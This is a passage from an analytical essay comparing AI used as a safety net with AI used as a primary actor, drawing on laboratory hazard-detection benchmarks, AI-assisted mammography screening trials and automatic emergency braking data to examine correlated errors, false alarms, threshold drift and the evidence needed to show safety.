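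An average of 60% corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.33, well below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found between frontier models judging answers. A person and a model may well be less alike than two models, but that doesn't justify assuming their errors are uncorrelated.

The medical evidence that Radpour cites also fits the more pessimistic assumption better. In Liu and colleagues (2025), AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, so 55% of the errors remained. In Taylor and colleagues (2025), AI tools reduced misdiagnoses in emergency medicine by 37%, so 63% remained. If AI support did as much for the ordinary researcher, the share of unnoticed hazards would fall from 20% to between 11% and 13%. Some of the remaining medical errors may have occurred because clinicians ignored good advice, so these figures don't show how much of the shortfall comes from correlated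 errors.

### What happens to the alerts

Radpour concedes that the gain depends on whether people act on what the AI tells them, and regards false alarms as mere friction compared with a missed hazard. But that friction affects whether people act. When GPT-5.2 found 70% of the unsafe factors in the robot's footage, only 42% of the factors it named were on the annotators' list, compared with 90% for people. Some of the extra warnings may have been sensible, but a researcher would still have had to read them.

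With that share of correct warnings, an AI that finds 700 of the 1,000 hazards issues about 1,675 warnings, of which 975 are false. Under the assumption of correlated errors, 620 of the correct warnings concern hazards the researcher has already noticed. The remaining 80 are both correct and new, about one in 21 of all warnings. With independent errors, the share would be one in 12.

Many of the remaining warnings are probably generic. When Li and colleagues gave models pictures from a different experiment, their average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The models kept about half their score without the right evidence, so part of what they wrote must have been general enough to suit many experiments. Researchers who read twenty reminders to wear gloves for each useful warning may well skip the useful one too.

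If the researcher ignores half of the useful warnings, another 40 hazards go unnoticed and the joint miss rate rises from 12% to 16%, which is still better than 20%. Checking the warnings also seems worth the effort, because each new hazard found comes with about 12 false alarms, and a fire does far more harm than 12 short interruptions. A busy researcher may disagree when nearly all of the warnings so far have been useless.

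People may also check less because an AI is checking, which does more damage than ignoring the AI's warnings. In the correlated example, the AI misses 300 hazards and the researcher finds 180 of them. A researcher who treats no warning from the AI as an all-clear will find fewer. If that number drops below 100, a fall of 44%, the laboratory overlooks more hazards than it did without the AI. If the researcher also ignores half of the useful warnings, a fall of 22% is enough to reach that point.

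At the extreme, the researcher checks only what the AI has flagged, and all 300 hazards the AI missed go through, compared with 200 when the researcher worked alone. The AI is then the primary actor in practice, even though its official role hasn't changed. Radpour calls uncritical deference the most dangerous regime but expects an AI that only advises or audits to avoid it. That seems too optimistic, since a researcher can defer to an auditor too. A laboratory can make such deference less likely by having researchers list the hazards themselves before they see the AI's list.

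### A reviewer and an agent

Radpour is right that 70% accuracy can be useful when an assistant reviews a plan that a researcher has already checked. If the assistant fails to mention static electricity, the laboratory is no worse off than before, provided that the researcher would have checked the plan anyway. But Zhou and colleagues are right that 70% is unsafe for an agent that designs and runs the experiment, because an agent that overlooks static electricity will carry out a procedure that contains the hazard.

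A single experiment also has many hazards. If there are five and the agent notices each with 70% probability, independently of the others, it notices all five in only 17% of experiments. An ordinary researcher would notice all five in 33%, and the two together would notice all five in 53% if their errors are correlated as above.

On tasks with moderate or high risk, Gemini-3-Pro underestimated the danger 23% of the time and GPT-5.2 33%, while Sun and colleagues give a figure of 5.5% for people. Replacing the person with either model would mean four to six times as many underestimated dangers. But if Gemini gave a second opinion and the laboratory always acted on the higher of the two ratings, the rate would fall from 5.5% to 1.3% if their errors were independent, and at worst it would stay at 5.5%. Stronger models released since then would presumably narrow the gap with people.

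Radpour's table also assumes a fixed number of hazards. This is reasonable for a reviewer, whose mistakes are mostly missed hazards and needless warnings, but an agent can create new hazards by choosing the wrong solvent or heating a sealed flask. In the robot test, GPT-5.2's plans scored 86.6% on average, nearly as high as the 88.4% for human plans, but only 50% of them passed, compared with 85% of the human plans. A plan that is mostly right can still fail on one step, so the average score is a poor guide to whether an agent should carry out a plan.

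In a common arrangement between the two, the model drafts the procedure and a researcher approves it. The researcher is then the safety net, but the assumed 80% no longer applies, because the model may make kinds of mistakes that people have never seen in ordinary laboratory work. The caution of Zhou and colleagues seems the better guide here.

An agent can have its own safety net, such as a temperature switch that cuts the heating. The switch is simple enough that Littlewood and Rushby's argument about a possibly perfect monitor applies to it, but no switch that simple recognises that two unlabelled liquids must not be mixed. Sun and colleagues require a robot to stop and alert someone at moderate risk and to refuse the task at high risk. Refusing a task before it starts is usually safe, but stopping halfway through a reaction that gives off heat can be dangerous because the robot may leave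 it without cooling.

### What a benchmark would have to record

Radpour asks for benchmarks that measure how often a person and an AI together detect a hazard, how correlated their errors are, and whether people act on the AI's advice. The correlation is the easiest to measure. Researchers and models have to answer the same questions, and the benchmark has to report results for each question so that anyone can count the hazards both missed. The 100 questions that Li and colleagues gave to both would already allow a rough count. Measurements of this overlap exist for coding agents.

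The test needs around 100 hazards that researchers missed to estimate, within about ten percentage points, how many of those the AI would miss too. If researchers miss 20% of hazards, that takes about 500 hazards in total. The test also has to include harmless plans, in realistic proportions, to measure false alarms. To measure the effect of ignored warnings and reduced attention, the testers would have to randomly assign researchers to work with or without the AI, then compare how many hazards each group overlooked.

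An agent has to be tested on whole experiments, and the results should include the hazards it introduced, how serious they were and whether it stopped in time. A single score for all hazards would count a missing label the same as a missing pressure relief valve. Li and colleagues have their question writers mark critical errors, which partly addresses this. Collecting enough cases is harder. To show by the rule of three that an agent misses at most one serious hazard in 1,000, testers would need to run it on 3,000 serious hazards without a miss. That is nearly as many as the open-ended questions of all kinds in LabSafety Bench.

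## Mammography: the same kind of AI as second look, second reader and only reader

Radpour had to assume how many hazards a laboratory researcher misses. In breast screening, researchers have counted the cancers that radiologists and AI system miss, alone and together, in studies of up to 460,000 women. They have also tried AI in roles ranging from prompting a radiologist to look again to reporting images that no radiologist sees.

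European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In Germany the two work independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the woman gets a *recall*, an invitation to further tests such as ultrasound. At the sites studied in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), about 42 of every 1,000 women got a recall, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had breast cancer.

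Most recalls are therefore false alarms, and the further tests usually rule out cancer within weeks. A missed cancer takes much longer to discover, because the woman gets the same all-clear as a healthy one. If doctors diagnose the cancer before her next screening, they count it as an *interval cancer*. Other missed cancers are found at the next screening, two or three years later.

### Two thresholds in one product

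The PRAIM study, by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists could read each examination in their usual software or in a viewer with an AI system from the Berlin company Vara. At least one of the two readers used the AI viewer for 260,739 women, and neither did for the other 201,079.

The AI tagged examinations as "normal" if they looked clearly harmless, and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before they opened the images. It also had an alert, which the study calls a safety net. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the viewer marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The AI was configured to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and to make 1.5% eligible for an alert. It gave no output for the rest.

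Separate models did the two jobs, and their developers tuned them in opposite directions. The alert had high specificity, meaning few false alarms, because each one interrupts a radiologist who has already reached a decision. If the alert misses a cancer, the woman has still had the usual double reading. The tag had high sensitivity, meaning few missed cancers, because radiologists spend less time on tagged examinations and may overlook a cancer there. Withholding the tag from a healthy woman's examination only adds some reading time.

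One score can also serve several roles at different thresholds. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to integrate AI, lists the settings from a 2023 simulation by Dahlblom with the AI product Transpara. Examinations scoring 3 or lower went unread, while the AI as second reader sent a case to the consensus conference only if it scored at least 8.74. Dahlblom chose the lower threshold to exclude about half of all examinations and the higher one to produce the usual number of conferences. Vara's thresholds were also set to meet target shares. A site can check such targets immediately, but it would need years to check a target for missed cancers.

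In PRAIM the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts. Cancer was found in 38% of these recalls, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That seems a little too strong, because the other reader may have sent some of these cases to the conference anyway. It is also unknown how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

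Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group, about one in 7,700. They recalled 1,905 women to find these cancers, or 95 for each one. At an average of 39 seconds per reading, double reading the tagged examinations takes about 170 hours for each cancer found.

The 204 cancers and the 20 are not directly comparable, because the alert added the 204 to what radiologists had found without it, while the 20 are cancers that radiologists found in examinations the AI had tagged normal. The radiologists could also see that tag as they read. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had rated normal, or one in 4,300. At that rate, they would have found 36 in the AI group. The numbers are small, and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI, so chance or selection may explain the difference. But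 the difference would also be expected if the tag made radiologists less attentive, so the 20 may understate what a careful human reading would find.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything, and recalls would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower. On its own, leaving examinations unread can only lose cancers, but this loss is smaller than the gain from the examinations that radiologists still read with the alert as a backup.

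These percentages depend on a statistical correction. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others. The AI viewer at first lacked a zoom that enlarges all four images together, and notes made in one viewer did not display well in another at the conference. Because of the switching, suspicious examinations accumulated in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis with one that gave most weight to the pairs of readers and types of examination for which use of the AI viewer was neither rare nor routine.

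Before the correction, detection was 8% higher in the AI group and recalls were 16% higher. The correction more than doubled the difference in detection and reversed the difference in recalls. A placebo analysis, which should find no effect, found one of only 0.8%, but with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The correction may well be right, but results that depend on it this much need support from a randomised trial.

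### Extra reader or replacement reader

In Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) compared 17 workflows using one AI system in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The study, GEMINI, included 10,889 women and ran the AI at four thresholds. In the only live workflow, two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a third settled disagreements. If they decided against a recall but the AI had flagged the case for one, two or three senior readers looked again.

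The AI flagged 1,345 examinations in this way. The senior readers recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. These 11 cancers were in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration without being recalled.

| | PRAIM alert | GEMINI extra reader |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examinations flagged | 0.9% | 12.4% |
| Flags per cancer found | 11 | 122 |
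| Recalls per cancer found | 2.7 | 5 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The table shows how much the false alarm rates of two safety nets for the same disease can differ, but not which AI is better, because the two studies used different products in different countries. One false flag in every eight examinations would be very irritating in the middle of a radiologist's work, but it was tolerable for a separate panel. The panel spent less than 30 seconds on 63% of the flags, and the total number of readings rose by 6%. More than half of the dismissals came after the panel checked the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not take into account, and saw no notable change.

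At a stricter threshold, the AI would have flagged 896 examinations and found 10 of the 11 cancers. Finding the eleventh therefore took 449 extra reviews and 10 extra recalls. That still seems worth it, since the reviews amount to perhaps a day or two of work for the panel.

De Vries and colleagues then simulated the AI as a replacement for the second reader. In the more cautious version, it replaced the second reader only if it agreed with the first that no recall was needed. They used a more sensitive threshold than when the AI was an extra reader, because an examination that the AI passes is no longer read by a second person. Human readings fell by 37% and recalls by 12%, and the programme would still have found all 106 cancers. By the rule of three, the true loss could still be as high as 3%. In another version, the AI could also confirm recalls and ran at the strictest of the four thresholds.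 That saved 44% of readings but missed one cancer.

The preferred workflow used the AI as second reader at the sensitive threshold and as extra reader at the stricter one. It would have found 10.4% more cancers with up to 31% fewer readings and about as many recalls. But the simulation assumes that the first reader works just as carefully when no second person will read the mammogram.

Availability also matters more when the AI replaces a reader. The AI could not read 1,260 examinations that fell outside its permitted uses, and a software fault kept another 4,992 from reaching it. When the AI is an extra reader, women whose examinations it cannot read still get ordinary double reading, but a programme that has given up its second readers would have to find people to read those examinations.

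Replacing a person with an AI also changes which cancers are missed. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, studied Transpara in 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists found 105 cancers. Adding the AI as a third reader found ten more but led to 149 more recalls. One radiologist and the AI would have found about 111 cancers, with only 15 more recalls than two radiologists. Replacing one radiologist keeps more than half of the gain in cancers found and avoids most of the extra recalls, so on these figures it looks like the better option.

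However, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a lower-risk type. The AI missed 13 cancers, including four of the 12 that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. An average radiologist would have missed about two of those 12. Twelve cases are too few to show a real difference, but a programme that compared only the total numbers of cancers found would not detect one if it existed.

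In the same data, the AI missed 11% of all 115 cancers. It missed about four of the 27 that an average radiologist missed, which gives a rough conditional miss rate of 15%. This suggests that the AI's misses overlap with a radiologist's much less than two frontier language models' errors overlap with each other. But the 115 exclude any cancer that all three readers missed, and including those would increase the overlap.

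British data on replacing a human reader with AI look more favourable. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, applied Google's system to the past mammograms of 115,973 women screened by the National Health Service (NHS). A human and the AI together missed 40 cancers that two humans had found, but flagged 231 that two humans had missed. About nine in ten of the cancers in both groups were "higher risk", but that category includes every invasive cancer, however slow-growing, so the figure doesn't show whether the AI finds more slow cancers at the expense of aggressive ones. The 231 cancers also still had to pass arbitration, and in Aberdeen the senior readers dismissed 96% of the AI's flags.

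### Examinations that nobody reads

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports AITIC, a trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain. It tested a strategy in which most examinations get no human reading. The AI system, Transpara, scored every examination from 1 to 10, and those scoring 7 or lower counted as normal. Two radiologists read only the rest, with the AI's help.

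Each examination also went through ordinary double reading, so every woman served as her own control. This *paired* design is efficient because both strategies are tested on the same cancers, and only those that one strategy found and the other missed affect the comparison. It also protected the women, since ordinary reading could still catch a cancer in an examination that the AI had classified as normal. The researchers could also count these cancers, which would be impossible in a programme that left such examinations unread.

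The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, while detection rose by 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the two strategies together found 252 cancers. Of these, 54 were found only by the AI strategy and 24 only by ordinary reading.

Of those 24 cancers, 11 were among the 19,917 examinations that no radiologist read under the AI strategy. Radiologists read the other 13 with AI support and did not recall the women. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with the AI to 54 missed without it. The fair comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy. The company adds that in ten of the 11 cases, only one of the two ordinary readers had noticed the cancer, so these cancers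 were probably subtle.

All 54 additional cancers came from AI support for the examinations that radiologists read, and a programme could use that support while still having radiologists read every examination. Leaving examinations unread lost 11 cancers, or 5.6% of the 198 that ordinary reading found. The trial allowed a relative loss of at most 5%, so leaving examinations unread would have failed on its own. The strategy passed because the additional cancers found with AI support more than made up for the loss.

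Nine of the 11 were in examinations by tomosynthesis, a technique that builds up a three-dimensional image from several X-rays. The workload figures for each technique show roughly how many examinations went unread:

| Examinations the AI rated normal | Number | Cancers radiologists found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, AI group | 154,891 | 20 | 1 in 7,700 |
| PRAIM, control group | 107,164 | 25 | 1 in 4,300 |
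| AITIC, ordinary mammography | about 10,800 | 2 | 1 in 5,400 |
| AITIC, tomosynthesis | about 9,100 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 |

The rates for ordinary mammography are similar in both countries, although the products and thresholds differed. The rate for tomosynthesis is about five times as high. The exact ratio means little because it is based on counts of only nine and two cancers, but a programme that wants to leave examinations unread would do better to start with ordinary mammograms.

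AITIC failed to show non-inferiority on recalls. *Non-inferiority* means that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, again 5%. Recalls rose by 14.8%, from 4.8% of women to 5.5%. An unread examination can't lead to a recall, so the increase came entirely from examinations that radiologists read with AI support. Recalls in PRAIM did not rise after correction, perhaps because Germany has consensus conferences. In Córdoba one reader's suspicion is normally enough for a recall, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*. The 220 or so additional recalls found cancer about as often as the others, in 13% of cases, so this failure seems less serious than it sounds.

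The paired design can't show whether the two strategies would lead to different numbers of interval cancers. If either strategy finds a cancer, the woman gets treatment, so it can't appear later as an interval cancer. Both strategies missed the remaining interval cancers, so their number is the same for both. The 11 cancers in the unread group also include only those that radiologists could see.

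### Interval cancers as the delayed test

Finding more cancers helps women only if those cancers would have harmed them. In PRAIM, detection rose by 1.0 per 1,000 women, of which 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these cases would never have become dangerous. A programme could therefore report a higher detection rate while missing more of the dangerous cancers, and the first sign would be interval cancers.

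They also include cancers that no reader noticed at screening. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, Google's system missed 9% of the cancers found at screening. It missed 46% of all cancers diagnosed within 39 months, and the first human reader missed 56%. Many of the later cancers were probably invisible or not yet there at screening, so the true miss rates are somewhere in between.

The best evidence on interval cancers is from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination, and it marked suspicious areas for them. This reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with ordinary double reading. With about 53,000 women in each group,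 that is roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 without.

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the ordinary rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial showed non-inferiority narrowly, because the upper limit was just below the 1.20 allowed by its 20% margin. Human reading fell by almost half without a large rise in interval cancers, but the trial doesn't show that they became rarer.

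The higher detection rate does not settle that question either. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, gives MASAI's detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. The AI group thus had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range for that difference of 0.7 fewer to 0.3 more. Most of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or never caused trouble. MASAI does provide the randomised support that PRAIM lacked, at least for a rise in detection.

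In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial can't show that it is safe to leave some unread. The review pooled MASAI with two other prospective studies but advised against using the result, partly because the studies tested different uses of AI. Of the other two, one replaced a reader with AI and the other gave AI support to a single reader.

A trial of unread examinations would have to be much larger. AITIC's 11 cancers amount to 0.35 per 1,000 women screened. If they all became interval cancers, they would raise MASAI's ordinary interval cancer rate by 20%, which is that trial's entire margin. PRAIM's 45 cancers among examinations rated normal would raise it by about 5%. To rule out a 5% rise when the two methods are equally good, a trial would need about 3,200 interval cancers, and therefore about 1.8 million women, in each group.

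### When the threshold drifts

Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's system at 12 London sites, where it read 9,266 examinations without affecting anyone's care. They had set its thresholds using older images, mostly from around 2016. In the test, in the winter of 2023–24, the AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers changed the thresholds, and the AI's rates dropped to 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the human readers at both services.

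The AI still ranked examinations from least to most suspicious as well as before, but the old thresholds were now in the wrong place. One likely cause was a newer type of X-ray machine. In the older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women examined on the newer type and 6.3% of those examined on the previous type. The human readers had also become more selective, and the mix of cases had changed.

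In London the scores had drifted upwards, which is less dangerous than drifting downwards. When the AI is an extra reader, upward drift gives a panel more flags to review. The AI in Aberdeen flagged 14.6% of examinations, up from 13.0% in an earlier study. Its maker had recommended recalibrating it, but time and governance constraints ruled that out. Upward drift creates more disagreements to settle when the AI is a second reader, and it means fewer examinations go unread by a person when the AI is the only reader.

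If the AI's scores drift downward instead, it would find fewer additional cancers as an extra reader, but women would still have the double reading they had before. As the second reader, it would agree too readily that nothing is wrong and miss some cancers that a second person would have noticed. As the only reader, it would rate more examinations as normal, including some with visible cancers, and nobody would look at them. The programme's figures would seem to improve, because the workload and the recalls would fall.

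Misses in the unread group are too rare to reveal such drift. Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year and leaves 57% of the examinations, or 11,400, unread. At PRAIM's overall rate of one in 5,800, about two of these would contain a cancer that radiologists would have found. If drift doubled that to four, nobody could distinguish the increase from chance, even after waiting years to learn of all four.

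The share of examinations that the AI rates normal is much easier to monitor. A rise from 57% to 62% would be noticeable within about a month. Kelly and colleagues similarly monitored the recall rate because they could not yet know which women had cancer. But neither figure would reveal a change that lowered the AI's scores for a few cancers and left its other scores unchanged.

Radiologists could also read a random sample of the examinations that the AI rates normal. If they read one in 20, they would read 570 a year at this site. By the rule of three, they would need more than five years without finding a visible cancer to show that fewer than one in 1,000 of the examinations rated normal contains one. Sites could pool their samples to finish sooner, but the pooled rate might hide a problem at one site with a new machine.

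Better software can also require a new threshold. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 examinations. The chance that an examination with a cancer found at screening scored higher than one without cancer rose from 94.9% with version 1.7 to 97.6% with version 2.1. AITIC's count of 11 missed cancers came from version 1.7, and a score of 7 from a newer version may indicate a different risk of cancer.

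### Permission to leave examinations unread

In September 2026 Vara announced the first European certificate for an AI that reports some mammograms without a radiologist (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). In organised screening, the AI may report examinations that it rates clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read all the others. Vara compares the AI to an earlier system that screens eyes for diabetic damage without a doctor. When ScreenPoint Medical described AITIC in March 2026, it noted that its own certificates did not cover examinations that no radiologist reads.

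Constantin points out that Vara's headline study, PRAIM, tested a different mode from the one certified. Radiologists in PRAIM read every examination, and the calculation for leaving some unread still assumed double reading of the rest. The certificate requires only one reader for the rest, so it permits a larger cut in human reading than the calculation covered.

Vara credits the certificate largely to its monitoring system. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that the system sets and monitors each site's threshold and tracks changes in X-ray equipment. According to MedTech Dive, the system also helped Vara meet the European Union's requirement for continuous human oversight of high-risk AI. People oversee the AI's statistics instead of individual examinations, which should catch drift like that in London quickly but is much less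 likely to catch a small rise in missed cancers.

A certificate lets a company sell its product for this use, but screening programmes have their own rules. The NHS programme, for example, requires two human readers. In January 2026, BreastScreen NSW in Australia decided to replace one of the two initial readers with AI for all first-time screenings. Rough (2026) reports in *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* that callbacks had dropped by 20% in a staged rollout.

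First screenings are a sensible place to start, because human readers have no earlier images for comparison. In the British data, Google's system recalled 7.1% of women at their first screening, compared with 11.8% for the first human reader, and found slightly more cancers. At later screenings the AI still found more cancers, but it recalled more women than the human readers did.

England began a much larger trial in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. If the trial has two equal groups and interval cancers are as common as in the data of Kelly and colleagues, each group will have about 1,000 interval cancers,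 enough to rule out a rise of about 9% in their number. British women are screened every three years, so the count would not be complete until about 2033.

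## Driving: automatic emergency braking and driverless cars

Cars already use AI in both roles. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a safety net that brakes when the driver seems to have failed to do so. A driverless car is a primary actor because it steers, accelerates and brakes on every mile. Both have to recognise when the car ahead has stopped. AEB counts as a success even though it prevents only about half of the crashes it targets, but a driverless car that braked for only half of the stopped cars in its path would soon crash.

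### Half of one crash type

The federal rule for AEB in the United States, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, aims to reduce deaths and injuries in crashes where the driver doesn't brake or brakes too weakly. If a collision is imminent, the car sounds an alarm and shows a red symbol, then brakes by itself. In some of the standard's tests, the brake pedal is pressed too gently one second after the alarm, and the car has to supply the missing force.

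The largest body of evidence comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. The study lacked data on how far each car had travelled, so it used the number of cars hit from behind as a rough measure of how much cars with and without AEB were on the road. This works because a car's own AEB should have little effect on how often other cars hit it from behind.

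| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 |
| Cars without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 |

Cars with AEB hit another vehicle 0.32 times for every time one hit them, which is 58% lower than the 0.76 times for cars without it. Newer cars also tend to crash less for other reasons. After adjusting for this and for factors such as the driver's age and the weather, NHTSA's *PARTS* estimated the difference at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 50%. The interval looks too narrow, since it accounts only for chance and the adjustments alone moved the result by nine points. But *PARTS* also reports that a separate analysis based on the mileage of individual vehicles gave 50%, so the estimate is probably about right.

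AEB has also improved, with the reduction rising from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found a 55% reduction in crashes with at least a moderate injury across all model years. The version that brakes for pedestrians and cyclists does much worse, with a reduction of only 9%.

These figures are close to a measured conditional miss rate, which the laboratory and mammography studies could only estimate roughly. Real drivers failed to avoid these crashes, and AEB failed to prevent about 51% of them. That 51% already includes any additional crashes caused by AEB making drivers careless. It also includes crashes in cars whose owners had switched the system off, because PARTS knew only whether a car had left the factory with it.

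PARTS found AEB less effective in the dark, in bad weather, on curves and with older drivers, all cases where drivers also struggle. It still makes sense to call the overall result a success, because AEB is being compared with a driver who was about to hit something. If AEB fails to brake, that driver is no worse off than in a car without it.

A system that only warns the driver may achieve much less. In the injury study, cars that only warned of drifting out of the lane did not have significantly fewer crashes in which a single vehicle left the road, while cars that also steered back into the lane had about 5% fewer.

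### Braking for no reason

Automatic emergency braking works without the driver's consent, so its false alarms are more dangerous than those of a warning light. If it brakes hard on an open road, the driver behind has to react to a danger the system created.

Drivers also need AEB very rarely. The United States had nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, or about 1.5 million miles per crash of this kind. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need AEB about once in 120 years.

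If AEB brakes needlessly once in 100,000 miles, which for this driver is once in eight years, it will do so about 15 times for every real demand and 30 times for every crash it prevents. AEB is still worthwhile if fewer than one in 30 needless stops causes a crash as bad as the ones it prevents. If it braked needlessly once in 5,000 miles, the limit would be one in 600.

The US standard has two tests for false activation, both at 50 mph. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. In the other, it drives through a gap of about 4.5 metres between two stationary cars. In both tests, the automatic system must add less than 0.25 g to the driver's own braking, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity.

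A car that passes can handle two well-known sources of error, but its false-alarm rate on real roads is still unknown. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 miles takes 300,000 miles without a false alarm, by the rule of three. The standard also prevents most owners from switching AEB off, even if it brakes too often.

Carmakers object mainly to the other half of the standard, which requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. A car that brakes at 0.9 g must start braking 0.6 seconds before it would otherwise hit a stopped vehicle at 25 mph, and 1.3 seconds before at 50 mph. An attentive driver might still have steered around the vehicle in that extra time. Requiring cars to prevent crashes at higher speeds therefore makes false alarms more likely, unless the sensors and predictions improve.

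John Bozzella, head of the carmakers' association, said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The association sued in January 2025, but the case has been on hold since February of that year. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Preliminary tests had shown that 2025 models still struggle at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency also asked for data on false braking and its dangers. It would have been better to have those data before setting the requirements in 2024.

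Most new cars have automatic emergency braking. Twenty carmakers have now met a voluntary 2016 pledge on the technology, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The pledge requires little. A system can qualify by slowing the car from 25 mph to 15 mph before it hits the test target. Many current systems do far better, but even a weak one helps a driver who hasn't braked.

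In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a software update could cause false collision warnings and needless emergency braking. Tesla quickly dealt with the danger by cancelling the update and disabling the function on affected cars. Their drivers temporarily lost a safety net but could still drive. A driverless taxi company whose cars have a braking fault, however, has to take them off the road.

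### From rare demands to every mile

To match the rear-end crash rate of a driver with AEB, a driverless car must be far more reliable than AEB itself. A driver alone has one rear-end crash in about 1.5 million miles, and a driver with AEB has one in about 2.9 million. As a safety net, AEB therefore fails to prevent about half of the crashes the driver would otherwise have. Suppose a driverless car in city traffic has to slow down for a vehicle ahead twice a mile. To match the driver with AEB, it can fail in only one of about 5.7 million such situations.

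Most of a driver's errors don't end in a crash, so the permitted rate depends on what counts as an error. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, alyssavance (2022) estimated that human drivers make one fatal error per 10 billion decisions, based on about one death per 100 million miles and a guess of 100 decisions per mile. A commenter, ArthurB, objected that few of these are life-or-death decisions, because drivers can correct most mistakes with their next decision. The objection seems right and is a good reason to count crashes per mile instead, but it doesn't change the post's main point that average benchmark scores are a poor measure of such rare failures.

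The post also described self-driving cars as stuck in "perpetual beta mode". Four years later, Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has reported driving over 4 million miles a week.

### How many miles without a death

About 40,900 people died on American roads in 2023. Vehicles traveled 3.2 trillion miles that year, so the rate was 1.28 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 235 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher.

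In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation with the rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and arrived at 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before selling their cars. Waymo's taxis now cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but they do so with paying passengers, so Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before launch still holds.

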